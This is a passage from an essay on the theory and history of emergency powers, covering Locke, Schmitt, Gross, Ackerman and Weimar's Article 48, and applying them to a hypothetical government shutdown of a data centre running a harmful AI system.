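In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar identifies emergencies mainly by their urgency and scale. She notes that urgency can last, as it does for a cancer patient who needs long treatment. But she thinks time limits make sense because the longer a threat continues, the more chance legislators have to pass a considered law. On her account, the 30 days can end while the danger continues, because the legislature has had time to decide which powers the government should have afterward.

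This answers much of the objection, but two difficulties remain. The legislature may be deadlocked on day 30. If more capable models keep appearing every few months, each may also pose a new urgent danger before legislators have dealt with the last one, and the series of short emergencies could in effect become permanent.

Lazar also rejects the idea, which many writers took from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, that ordinary rules do not apply in emergencies. In her view, normal and emergency rule differ only in degree, because states restrict rights for the sake of order every day, for example by imprisoning criminals, and urgency and scale only shift the balance between the two. Leaders therefore remain answerable to the usual moral standards and have to justify each measure. In *The Norms of Crisis Government*, she criticises both those who free leaders from moral constraint in an emergency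 and those who deny that emergency powers can ever be justified.

Lazar's view suits AI well, since an order to stop one system is close to what regulators already do. If emergencies differ from ordinary times only in degree, citizens may not notice when emergency measures have become normal. But her view still allows the law to draw a sharp line. A public declaration with a fixed end date gives people something to check, even if nothing morally special happens on that date.

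### Whether the power can be taken back

In the United States, Congress finds it very hard to end an emergency that a president has declared. The Cato Institute points out that the president can veto a resolution ending the emergency, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. It adds that each party loses interest in limiting presidential power when its own candidate wins the White House.

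The type of power matters as much as the rules for ending it. Ordering a company to switch off a model gives the government no new capability, and a court can let the company restart the model. If the government instead takes over the model and runs it, it gains a tool that might help it monitor opponents or detect threats that justify keeping control. Rozenshtein warns that a president's own AI systems may soon help decide what counts as an emergency. The sixth premise is therefore much easier to accept for a shutdown than for a seizure.

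Some scholars think that good institutions can contain the risk. The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend some uses of emergency powers for beneficial ends. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, accused them of excusing presidents who abuse the law for purposes they like. Chachko and Linos replied on the blog Notice & Comment that they were proposing a test for courts, to be used only in stable democracies where judges actively review emergency measures and clear sunset provisions limit them. These conditions make their position more plausible, but leave it with little to offer where judges defer to the government or a secret AI incident never reaches a court.

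### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a government sees signs that an AI system may cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The legislature needs 14 days to debate a shutdown, and there is a 10% chance that the disaster will happen in that time. An immediate order would prevent half the harm. Acting now rather than after the debate therefore avoids an expected harm of 10% × 50% × $100 billion, or $5 billion. The calculation leaves out later harm because the legislature could have acted by then.

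Suppose also that acting without the legislature adds two percentage points to the chance that the government's emergency powers become entrenched, and that entrenchment would cost another $100 billion. Putting a dollar value on lost democratic control is crude, but it allows a comparison. The expected cost is 2% × $100 billion, or $2 billion, so the government should act. The table gives the value at which each input, with the others held fixed, would reverse that answer.

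| Input | Starting value | Waiting is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster during the debate | 10% | below 4% |
| Share of the harm that the order prevents | 50% | below 20% |
| Cost of the disaster | $100 billion | below $40 billion |
| Length of the debate, with the risk spread evenly over it | 14 days | below about 5.6 days |
| Added chance of entrenchment | 2% | above 5% |
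| Cost of entrenchment | $100 billion | above $250 billion |

Shutting down one system may cost little, but if the order stopped every frontier model and cost more than $3 billion over the fortnight, waiting would again be better.

Bypassing ordinary procedure might prevent a disaster that could kill everyone, but it could also lead to lasting rule by an unaccountable government that controlled powerful AI, which might be impossible to reverse. Because both harms would be enormous, very weak evidence of the disaster does not settle whether to act. The answer depends mostly on the probabilities, which nobody can estimate well. The officials who would gain power are also likely to supply the estimates, and they may overstate the danger or underestimate the risk that they would keep that power. Some people would reject this weighing of harms altogether because they think citizens have a right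 to decide even when officials would decide better.

Legislators have the most control over the length of the debate. With a finished bill and a way to meet remotely, they might need only one day. On the starting figures, acting without them would then avoid less than $0.4 billion of expected harm, at an expected cost of $2 billion from entrenchment, so the government should wait for the vote.

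## Rival theories of where emergency authority comes from

Suppose a minister learns at nine one evening that an AI system running in a data centre is breaking into hospital networks. The operator disputes the evidence and refuses to stop the system. No statute lets the minister compel the operator to stop it, and parliament cannot meet for five days. At ten she orders the data centre shut down, and its engineers obey.

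Waiting might have cost lives, so she may have made the right choice, but she may still have lacked the authority to make it. Her authority affects whether the company had a duty to obey and whether it can claim damages if she was wrong. On some theories, her authority comes from the purpose of the order, or from the fact that somebody had to decide. On others, it can only come from rules made before the emergency, so she has none tonight.

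### Locke's prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke gives the minister the most generous answer. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that rulers need a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without a law and sometimes against one. They need it because legislators cannot foresee everything and may be too slow. In an example close to the minister's case, he said that when a house is burning, the law should not stop people from pulling down an innocent neighbour's house to keep the fire from spreading. The owner of the data centre may be like that neighbour, because it only rented machines to the operator.

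On Locke's view, a minister needs nobody's approval afterwards, because the people have silently agreed in advance to acts that serve them. Gross objects in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that Locke gives rulers the benefit of the doubt. If the people think a ruler has abused the power, Locke offers them no judge on earth, and their only remedy is to revolt. Revolt is not a realistic remedy for a company that has lost a week's business through a minister's mistake.

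Locke is surely right that no legislature can list every emergency. But his theory leaves a minister to judge whether her own order serves the public. He also saw that good rulers could endanger liberty, because worse successors would treat their acts as precedents. A minister who rightly shuts down a data centre during an AI crisis may make it easier for a later one to shut down a newspaper's servers.

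### Schmitt's sovereign

Carl Schmitt's arguments served the governments that ruled by decree at the end of the Weimar Republic. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a danger to the state so extreme that existing rules did not provide for it. The sovereign decides both that such a danger exists and what to do about it. Schmitt thought that rules depend on normal conditions, so no rule can settle in advance when conditions have stopped being normal or how far the response may go. He thought a constitution could at most indicate who may act.

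Schmitt was right that careful drafting cannot remove the need for someone to decide, and this applies to the triggers that Cato and Chatham House want for AI. But his theory does very little to support the minister's authority. It identifies who holds the final power without giving the company any reason to accept her order, and the leader of a successful coup would qualify just as easily. The minister also fails his test, because the attack on the hospitals does not threaten the state's existence, and in five days parliament can reverse her order and remove her from office. Under his theory, the sovereign would be whoever could stop parliament from doing so.

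### Gross and open lawbreaking

Gross wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American lawyers were arguing over military tribunals and detention. He thought the two usual approaches to emergencies had failed. One applies ordinary law unchanged, which he considered naive because governments will do whatever they believe is necessary. The other changes the law to fit the crisis, and those changes tend to remain after the crisis ends.

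His "extra-legal measures" model leaves the law unchanged and accepts that officials may sometimes break it. They must openly admit breaking it and explain why. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish or approve. Approval might come through re-election, a pardon or an act of indemnity, which frees officials from liability. Under this model, the minister has no legal authority tonight and should say so when she announces the order.

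Gross separates two questions that Locke had merged. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question", a term he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is whether any available choice is free of serious moral wrong. His example is a prisoner who knows where a bomb is. Gross would keep an absolute ban on torture, but he expects the police would break it and thinks they should then have to answer for it. In the minister's case, switching off the data centre may be the best choice and still do the owner a wrong, and the owner could deserve compensation even if parliament approves.

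Gross's model depends on the official not knowing whether approval will come. An official who might lose office or go to prison has good reason to break the law only when the need is very clear. Gross cites Thomas Jefferson, who believed his purchase of Louisiana from France in 1803 went beyond the Constitution. Jefferson compared himself to a guardian who makes a good bargain for a child without permission. If the child later disowned the bargain, the guardian would have to get out of the scrape as best he could. But Jefferson wrote this in a private letter, and Gross concedes that Jefferson may not have lived up to his own standard.

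*Models of extra-legality*, a later chapter by Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009), distinguishes this model from the realist view in international relations, which is also used to argue for acting outside the law. In his article, Gross had already rejected the claim that democracies may ignore legal "niceties" because terrorists do. He wants officials to break the law openly so that the law keeps its meaning.

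Some lawyers share part of this concern. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck sets out the argument that lawyers and judges who invent legal reasons for a "necessary" measure can do more harm to the rule of law than the measure itself. He compares it to running a red light on the way to an emergency room. The driver had a good reason but still broke the law, and no judge should pretend otherwise. The minister's lawyers might persuade themselves that an old flood statute covers data centres. It seems better for her to admit that she lacks the power, because her successors could also use the strained reading of the statute.

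Yet an openly unlawful order is a weak tool against a private company, because the operator has little reason to obey a minister who admits that she cannot compel it. Engineers who carry out the order could also be held liable. Gross gives the example of George Little, an American naval captain during the hostilities with France around 1800. Congress had allowed the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered captains to seize those coming from French ports as well, and Little captured a Danish ship that had just left one. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages, because a president's order could not make the seizure lawful. Congress later reimbursed him, but he could not have counted on that.

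The model therefore works best when the state can carry out the act itself, for instance by having a public utility cut the power, and when the officials who carry it out know that they may be liable. The public must also be able to judge the result, but if the hospitals recover after the shutdown, voters may not be able to tell whether the minister stopped the attack or switched off the wrong machines just as the attack ended.

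In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman raises a graver objection. He asks what will stop officials who make a virtue of lawlessness in a panic from stirring up more panic and making arbitrary rule permanent. Gross relies on the public to refuse. That may be reasonable for a single five-day shutdown, since parliament will soon meet and the minister has gained little power. It is much less reassuring if she has taken over the AI company and can use its systems.

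### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the check

Holmes was answering Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who warn against too much procedure and think that lawyers overrate legal limits in general. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they argue that legislators and judges lack the information and speed to manage a crisis, know this, and so defer to the executive. On their account the effective limits are political, because leaders face elections and public opinion and need other people to believe them.

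Leaders who aren't trusted get little cooperation, so even selfish ones have reasons to accept limits. The minister could call the leader of the opposition before ten o'clock, ask engineers from a rival company to check the logs, and promise an independent review. No law requires these steps, but they might be why the engineers obey her. Posner and Vermeule are probably right that tonight her credibility matters more than her legal powers.

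They are less helpful afterward, when the company sues and a court needs some basis for deciding the case. The next election may be three years away, and voters will judge the shutdown together with taxes and schools. If the company is foreign, its owners have no vote.

*The Bound Executive* (2021) tested the idea of an unconstrained executive against the 2020 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments continued to limit many national leaders. This counts against the claim that legal checks disappear in a crisis. But those checks worked over weeks and months, so Posner and Vermeule could still be right about the first night of a crisis.

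### The Roman dictator and Rossiter's rules

The minister judged there was an emergency, then used the power that her own judgement seemed to justify. The Roman Republic had a rule against this. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, the two heads of government who served for a year, appoint a dictator, but the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. Ackerman, following the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, points out that because consuls had to hand power to someone else, they had good reason to resist appointing a dictator unless the danger was real.

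A Roman dictator took office for a particular task, such as fighting a war, and could serve no more than six months. He depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and by Ackerman's account none overstayed the limit. The limit worked only as long as powerful Romans respected it. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC without a time limit, after more than a century of disuse, and Julius Caesar later took it for life.

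Rossiter tried to adapt the Roman dictatorship in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which examined Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He believed that a democracy in serious danger must temporarily concentrate power, and he listed eleven conditions for doing so safely. The people who will hold the power should not decide when the arrangement begins or ends. The government should provide for the arrangement's end from the start, no measure should have permanent effects, and officials should remain answerable for everything they do.

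The argument for having one party declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers has grown stronger since then. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) notes that the United States had been in one state of emergency or another for forty years, and argues that presidents now find it easy and tempting to invent crises to gain power. Requiring someone else to declare the emergency makes this harder, but only if that person doesn't benefit from declaring it. The consuls had a reason to hold back because they lost power when they named a dictator, whereas a technical agency whose budget grew with every AI emergency would have a reason to declare more of them.

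Ackerman doubts that a modern democracy would want to replace its most experienced leaders when the danger is greatest. He mentions Churchill, whom few in Britain would have wanted to push aside in 1940. But a shutdown needs much less power than a war, so the prime minister could stay in office without the power to order a shutdown. The law could let the minister request one, a panel outside the government decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and a regulator give the order. A panel member would have to be on call at night, as judges already are in many countries.

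Rossiter's rules are no help to the minister tonight, because nobody has set up a panel. They also allow a far wider concentration of power than her problem requires. They are mainly useful for testing a law that parliament writes beforehand.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wanted a government to be able to respond to a terrorist attack without a moment of panic restricting freedom permanently. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only until the legislature could vote, which would take one week if it was sitting and two at most if it was not. After that, the emergency would continue only with the legislature's approval, and each stage would need a larger majority than the last. He calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

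| Stage | What keeps the emergency in force | Members out of 100 who can end it by voting no |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive's declaration | No vote yet |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

After about half a year, then, just over a fifth of the members could end the emergency. Ackerman expects this to affect behaviour from the beginning. A government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason to use its powers with restraint. Legislators who dislike the powers can support them at first, when they would pass anyway, and oppose them later without looking careless about security. If the emergency ends, the majority needed to declare a new one falls back by the same steps over the same periods. Without this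 rule, a government could let an emergency lapse and restart it the next day with a bare majority.

South Africa already had a simple version. Under section 37 of its constitution, a simple majority can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60% of the National Assembly. Ackerman welcomes this but considers one step too few. The African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in the previous election, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own.

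Under the escalator, the executive needs opposition votes, which gives it a new reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The governing party would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. The committees would see all government documents immediately, decide which to publish, and report to the legislature before each renewal. In the minister's case, many of the important documents would be the operator's logs, so a law modelled on this proposal would also have to give the committees access to company records.

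Ackerman would also pay everyone the security services detained and reclaim the money from those later convicted. The payments would come from the services' own budgets, to give them a reason to release innocent people quickly. He contrasts this with the $20,000 Congress gave in 1988 to each surviving Japanese American interned during the Second World War. He calculates that this came to $3.36 for each day of a two-year confinement, after allowing for interest.

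It also seems fair to compensate a landlord or a customer who loses service because of the minister's order, and less fair to compensate an operator who refused to stop an attack. But for AI, the incentive to avoid mistakes might be too strong. A department that had to pay for every mistaken shutdown from its own budget could hesitate while hospitals were failing. Paying from a general fund would make the cost easier to bear.

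The trigger is harder to adapt. Ackerman insists on an actual attack and rejects a "clear and present danger" test, because security services always report serious threats and their reports are secret. His draft clause refers to a terrorist attack that kills large numbers of civilians. The break-in at the hospitals would not meet that standard tonight, and neither would the theft of a model that nobody had yet used. A version for AI could require actual damage instead of many deaths. This would stop officials from acting on alarming predictions alone, but they would have to wait for the first damage, which might be too late if a system had already copied itself to many places.

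### The objections to an emergency constitution

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a reply to Ackerman in the same journal, Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge point out that he gives rules for starting and ending an emergency but leaves the powers themselves vague. Often he seems to mean detention, but the list of possible measures in his later essay, *This Is Not a War* (2004), looks open-ended to them. They also argue that his scheme is unconstitutional if it allows acts that the US Constitution forbids, and adds nothing if it does not.

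They add that treating an emergency as separate from ordinary law encourages people to forget it. Courts and citizens learn from the wrongs their predecessors justified, and they may learn less from wrongs that belong to a period that no longer counts. Ackerman's plan would preserve at least some of that memory, because it includes a legislative inquiry after every emergency, with a public report within a year.

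The dilemma has less force in the minister's case, because she lacks power only in the sense that parliament never gave it to her. A constitution may well allow a legislature to authorise a narrow shutdown order, with compensation and a hearing, even if it would never allow detention without evidence. Ackerman himself distinguishes restrictions on property after a disaster from the detention of suspected enemies, and thinks the property restrictions are much less open to political abuse.

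In *The Priority of Morality*, David Cole (2004) criticises Ackerman's aim of calming the public. He argues that detaining people without suspicion to reassure others treats them as a means to a public relations end, and that it should reassure nobody. Switching off a machine does not wrong anyone in the same way, but Cole's point about reassurance still applies. If the minister did not know which data centre was running the system and closed a well-known one to show she was in control, she would harm its customers and leave the hospitals no safer.

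The escalator could also be repealed. Ackerman knew that his plan could not become an amendment to the US Constitution and proposed putting much of it in an ordinary statute, which a later statute can usually change. A majority that had lost a vote at 60% could try to repeal the 60% rule. Having to do so in public might deter it, but a country that wants the rule to hold against a determined majority needs to put it in its constitution.

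### Statutes and judges

In *The Law of the Exception*, John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004) distinguish emergency powers written into a constitution, on the Roman pattern, from powers that a legislature confers by ordinary statute. They argue that since the Second World War, established democracies have mostly left their constitutional emergency powers unused and relied on statutes instead. Under these statutes, the legislature delegates limited powers to the executive, watches how it uses them and can change them, while the courts stay open.

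This theory fits a shutdown well, since the legislature can make the power as narrow as it likes. Its weakness is that emergency statutes look like other laws and can stay in force long after they are needed. It also requires the legislature to act beforehand. Because parliament passed no statute, the minister has no authority under this theory, and parliament is partly at fault. Legislators also have no standard constitutional pattern to copy. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a statistical study, compares constitutions on six elements of their emergency provisions and sorts them into six distinct groups.

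The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), also thinks that public authority comes only from law, but his idea of law includes more than statutes. Officials must be able to justify their acts by principles such as fairness and equality, and judges must be able to test the justification. He opposes both Schmitt and Gross because each accepts a place where law does not reach, which Dyzenhaus calls a legal black hole. He considers a "grey hole" even worse. In a grey hole, the law provides a hearing or a right of appeal so weak that the government can do as it pleases while appearing to obey the law.

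He would want the minister to spend the hour between nine and ten looking for a judge. The operator now knows about the accusation and may be breaking the law on computer intrusion if it lets the attack continue. A judge on duty could hear both sides by telephone and perhaps order the operator to stop. The minister would then have real authority tonight without any emergency statute, so she should try this first.

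A judge without technical help may simply accept the minister's account, which would make the hearing a grey hole. Dyzenhaus's remedy is to design suitable institutions in advance. One that interests him is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where lawyers with security clearance can challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who are not allowed to see it. A similar court for AI emergencies could have engineers on call to examine a company's logs, but it would have to be created before an emergency began.

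The judge may also refuse because no existing law covers the case. Under Gross's model, the minister could still order the shutdown, admit that it is illegal and face the consequences. But she would be acting after an independent judge had heard her evidence and refused, so parliament should demand a much better explanation than if she had been unable to reach a judge.

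## Weimar's Article 48 and Germany's postwar emergency constitution

Unlike the minister who shut down the data centre, the president of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy (1919–1933), had a written emergency power, and Article 48 of the constitution made it very broad. Parliament could cancel anything the president did under Article 48, yet Hitler still used it to help destroy the republic. In 1968 West Germany's parliament wrote longer and much narrower emergency rules, which still apply. They address many of Weimar's failures, but parliament wrote them with armies, insurgents and floods in mind, so they only partly fit an AI emergency.

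### What Article 48 allowed

Under Article 48, the president could send soldiers to make a state government carry out its duties under national law. When he saw a serious threat to public security and order, he could also act alone and take whatever measures he thought necessary. He could then suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property.

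The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each decree. The president had to immediately report any measure to the Reichstag, the elected lower house, and withdraw it if a majority there demanded this.

These checks had several weaknesses. The president both declared the emergency and used the emergency powers, and he appointed the chancellor who countersigned his orders. Article 48 did not define a threat to public order or set a time limit. The constitution promised a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. Another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag, the only body able to overrule him, with a new election due within 60 days.

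### From Ebert's decrees to government by decree

The republic's first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, invoked the article 136 times before his death in 1925. He faced attempted coups, hyperinflation, and the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. In October 1923 he sent troops into Saxony and Thuringia to remove Communists from the state governments. He generally acted with the agreement of the government and parliament. He also let the government use the article against inflation, although it was unclear whether the article's phrase "security and order" covered the economy.

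According to Schneider (1953), the inflation and the Ruhr occupation also led the Reichstag to pass laws that let the government legislate by itself for a fixed period. Such an arrangement was therefore already familiar when Hitler asked for one.

The article's parliamentary check faced a serious test in July 1930, when Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who led a minority government, tried to close a budget deficit, mostly with higher taxes. According to the chronology in Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Weimar Republic*, the Reichstag rejected his bill on 16 July by 256 votes to 193, and President Paul von Hindenburg issued a modified version as an emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and soon reissued the measures in a new decree that also put the entire budget into force.

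No earlier government had used a decree to enact a bill that the Reichstag had voted down. The Reichstag had decided against the government twice, so it was not too slow or too divided to decide. People who want a president to bypass a deadlocked legislature over AI need to explain how they would stop the president from treating a defeat as a deadlock.

In the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had moved the annulment in July, now feared that another election would help Hitler and began to tolerate Brüning's decrees. In the new Reichstag, motions to annul one decree failed by 292 to 254 in a roll-call vote, according to an index in the Reichstagsprotokolle, the official record of debates. The Reichstag could still annul decrees, but members who expected a dissolution to make things worse had a strong reason not to.

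| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 |

Counts vary slightly, and Schneider gives 42 decrees for 1931. By 1932 the president was issuing twelve decrees for every law that parliament passed.

The next chancellor, Franz von Papen, had almost no support in the Reichstag. The Reichstagsprotokolle list Communist and Social Democratic motions to annul his economic decree of 4 September 1932, and another requesting that the government delay the remaining parts until the Reichstag had voted. On 12 September the Reichstag voted 512 to 42 against Papen. He had put a dissolution order on the table during the vote, and his government treated the result as void.

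### The takeover of Prussia

On 20 July 1932 Papen used Article 48 against Prussia, the state where about three fifths of Germans lived. Hindenburg made him commissioner for Prussia, and he removed its ministers, who were mainly Social Democrats. Papen justified this by saying that Prussia could not keep order, and three days earlier street fighting in Altona had killed 18 people. But his own government had helped to cause the emergency a month before by lifting a ban on the Nazi stormtroopers, which made such violence more likely.

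The dismissed ministers sued in the State Court, which heard constitutional disputes, and Carl Schmitt was one of the lawyers who argued against them. The judges ruled on 25 October, more than three months after the takeover. They found that Prussia had not neglected its duties, so the president could not punish it for neglect. But they accepted that the unrest justified a temporary commissioner. The ministers remained Prussia's lawful government and could still represent it in the upper house, while Papen kept control of the police and the administration.

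The ruling partly favoured the ministers but gave them almost nothing they could use. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the largest police force in the country.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

The Reichstag building burned on 27 February 1933, six days before an election. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree "for the protection of people and state", which the government justified as a defence against Communist violence. Until further notice, it suspended all seven rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend, and it let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police could now hold opponents without bringing them before a judge. The decree stayed in force until the end of the Nazi regime in 1945.

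Historians have debated how new the Reichstag Fire Decree was. Raithel (2000) describes a school of thought, led by Hans Mommsen, that stresses its similarity to the decree Papen's government had used in Prussia and to an army draft from November 1932. Mommsen argued that conservatives had prepared the tools Hitler used. But the Reichstag Fire Decree covered the whole country, had no end date, and gave power to Hitler's cabinet, whereas the Prussian decree had relied on an army commander.

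The Enabling Act followed on 24 March and let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* links the Act to the precedent of Article 48. That seems right politically, but the Act's legal basis was the ordinary rule for amending the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority.

*Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 1992), a collection of documents on the Enabling Act, notes that the government had shut out all 81 Communist deputies. Otto Wels explained in a speech why the Social Democrats would vote against the Act, which passed by 444 votes to 94. Even if all the Communists and the 26 missing Social Democrats had voted no, it would have received 444 of 645 votes, or nearly 69%. The votes of the Catholic Centre Party and the smaller liberal and conservative parties were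 therefore decisive. But stormtroopers were in the building and members knew that the police were already arresting opponents, and a supermajority rule offers little protection when members are afraid to vote no.

The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and their Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and 1939. In 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree. The time limit had no effect because no one independent of him could enforce it.

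### Whether Article 48 caused the collapse

In the 1950s the historian Werner Conze argued that the parties had already made parliamentary government unworkable by 1930, and that rule by decree filled the gap. Karl Dietrich Bracher thought that rule by decree was the first stage of the collapse, because it relieved the parties of the need to compromise.

The evidence for 1930 favours Bracher. The Nazis and Communists together then held 66 of 491 seats, so the other parties had enough seats for a majority. Several of them had governed together until March, when they fell out over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Article 48 let Brüning obtain a decree within hours of losing the vote. Without it, he would have had to bargain with the Social Democrats or resign.

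By the summer of 1932, Conze's explanation works better. The Nazis and Communists won 319 of 608 seats that July, enough to block any democratic government, and no emergency clause could have produced a majority against them. Ebert's record also suggests that the text of Article 48 alone did not doom the republic, since he used it more often than Hindenburg did between 1930 and 1932. The article seems to have been most harmful while a majority was still possible but difficult to form, because it let politicians avoid the work of forming one.

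### The rules of 1949 and 1968

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), West Germany's constitution and now that of united Germany, gave the president no power to rule by decree. The Bundestag, the elected lower house, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties cannot combine to bring down a government without agreeing on a replacement.

A chancellor in Brüning's position has a much narrower option. If the chancellor loses a confidence vote and the Bundestag rejects an urgent bill, the bill can still become law with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. No government has ever used this procedure, which is available for only six months in a chancellor's term and cannot change the constitution.

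The Basic Law at first had no full set of rules for war. The Western Allies, whose troops were in the country, kept the right to protect them in an emergency until West Germany adopted its own emergency rules. The Bundestag did so in 1968, mainly through rules for a "state of defence", meaning an armed attack on the country or an imminent threat of one. The table pairs each main rule with the failure it can be read as addressing.

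| Weimar failure | Present rule | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The president decided alone that there was an emergency | The Bundestag decides by two thirds of votes cast, on the government's application and with the Bundesrat's consent | 115a |
| The trigger was any threat to public order | The trigger is armed attack or the imminent threat of one | 115a |
| Presidents dissolved a Reichstag that annulled decrees | Nobody can dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence | 115h |
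| A president legislated when parliament was divided | A Joint Committee replaces parliament only if it cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum | 53a, 115e |
| The State Court could not protect Prussia | Nobody may impair the Constitutional Court, and the Joint Committee can change the law on the Court only as far as the Court agrees is necessary | 115g |
| Hitler held an election while the police were arresting his opponents | Terms that would expire run until six months after the state of defence ends | 115h |
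| The Fire Decree lasted until further notice | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can end the state of defence at any time | 115l |
| The police held opponents indefinitely without a judge | A wartime law can extend detention without a judge to four days at most | 115c |
| The Enabling Act let the cabinet override the constitution | The Joint Committee cannot amend or suspend the constitution | 115e |
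| Opponents had no constitutional right to resist a takeover | All Germans may resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy exists | 20 |

The Joint Committee is a small emergency parliament with 48 members, one from each of the 16 states and 32 from the Bundestag. The Bundestag's seats are divided among the parties in proportion to their size, and members of the federal government cannot hold them. The committee can replace both chambers if it finds that parliament is unable to meet, which requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. In principle, 25 members could therefore make that finding. The committee's laws lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends, and parliament can repeal them earlier.

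These rules make an emergency harder to start than to stop. Declaring one takes a two-thirds vote, while a simple majority of the Bundestag can end it with the Bundesrat's agreement. But a state of defence can continue without further votes, whereas Ackerman's escalator requires a government to keep winning larger majorities. The constitution does require parliament to end a state of defence without delay once the danger has passed.

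Extending terms automatically avoids an election like that of March 1933 and ensures that the country always has a parliament. But it has a similar weakness, because German members would not have to defend each delay as British members did in wartime, when every extra year required a new Act.

The right of resistance is mostly symbolic, since it applies only when courts and elections no longer work. A citizen could not use it to justify sabotaging a data centre while the courts still worked.

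### The protests of 1968

Many West Germans thought the amendments would bring back Article 48. Students, trade unionists, writers and academics had campaigned against the drafts for years, and some shortened the German word for emergency laws to "NS laws", where "NS" also stood for National Socialist. On 11 May 1968 tens of thousands marched on Bonn, the capital, while trade unions held a separate rally in Dortmund.

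The Bundestag passed the amendments on 30 May by 384 votes to 100. Most of the Free Democrats and dozens of Social Democrats voted against them. The critics had a strong argument that the two-thirds rule did not give the opposition a veto, because the two largest parties were governing together and held about nine tenths of the seats.

The pressure seems to have affected the text. A central fear of the unions was that emergency measures would be used against strikes, and the Basic Law forbids the authorities to direct them against strikes over pay and working conditions. Parliament also narrowed the army's role. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2012), the Bundestag's legal committee separated disasters from political unrest to make it harder to use soldiers as an armed force at home.

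No German government has ever declared a state of defence, so nobody knows whether the safeguards would hold under pressure. The worst abuses of 1930 to 1933 would, however, now be plainly illegal.

### An AI emergency without an armed attack

If an AI system with no human attacker behind it were disabling hospitals in several German states, the table above would be largely irrelevant, because a state of defence requires an attack by armed force. If a foreign government had launched the system and it was killing people on a large scale, lawyers could argue that this was an armed attack. But as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, nobody may know for days who is responsible.

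The Joint Committee cannot take over outside a state of defence, so Germany has no substitute legislature if a cyberattack alone stops the Bundestag from meeting. The president of the Bundestag can recall it early and must do so if the chancellor asks, but that helps only if members can travel or vote remotely. Terms of office would not be extended without a state of defence either, so a government that wanted to postpone an election because of an AI incident would need to amend the constitution, which takes two thirds of both chambers.

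The Bundestag could declare a "state of tension", again by a two-thirds vote. The Basic Law does not define the term, but lawyers usually understand it as the period before a possible armed attack. The declaration activates laws prepared for defence and could allow the government to assign men liable for military service to civilian work. A government might be tempted to use it to draft engineers. That would stretch a power meant for the approach of war, much as Ebert's government stretched "security and order" to cover inflation.

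The rules on internal emergency apply to an imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the country or one of its states. An AI system that cut power across Germany might qualify, but one that disabled a few hospitals would not. The federal government could then take command of the police in a state that was unable or unwilling to act. It could also use soldiers to protect civilian property, but could send them into combat only against organised armed insurgents, a category that does not include software. Either chamber could order the soldiers to withdraw.

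The disaster rules in Article 35 fit the hospital case best. A state can request help from other states or the armed forces after a natural disaster or grave accident. If the danger affects more than one state, the federal government can order states to share their police and can deploy soldiers to support them. It must end these measures when the danger is over, or earlier if the Bundesrat demands it.

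### The rulings of 2006 and 2012

Two Constitutional Court decisions on a 2005 law determine how far soldiers can go under these rules. The law let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane that terrorists were using as a weapon. In 2006 the Court struck down that power, holding that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity. It also held that soldiers helping in a disaster could use only the kind of equipment available to the police.

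In 2012 the full Court changed its position on equipment, but not on the passengers. As the Federal Constitutional Court explained, the drafters of 1968 had mainly been thinking of the floods that hit northern Germany in 1962, but this did not prevent the rules from covering new kinds of threat. Soldiers may now use military weapons in a disaster under strict conditions:

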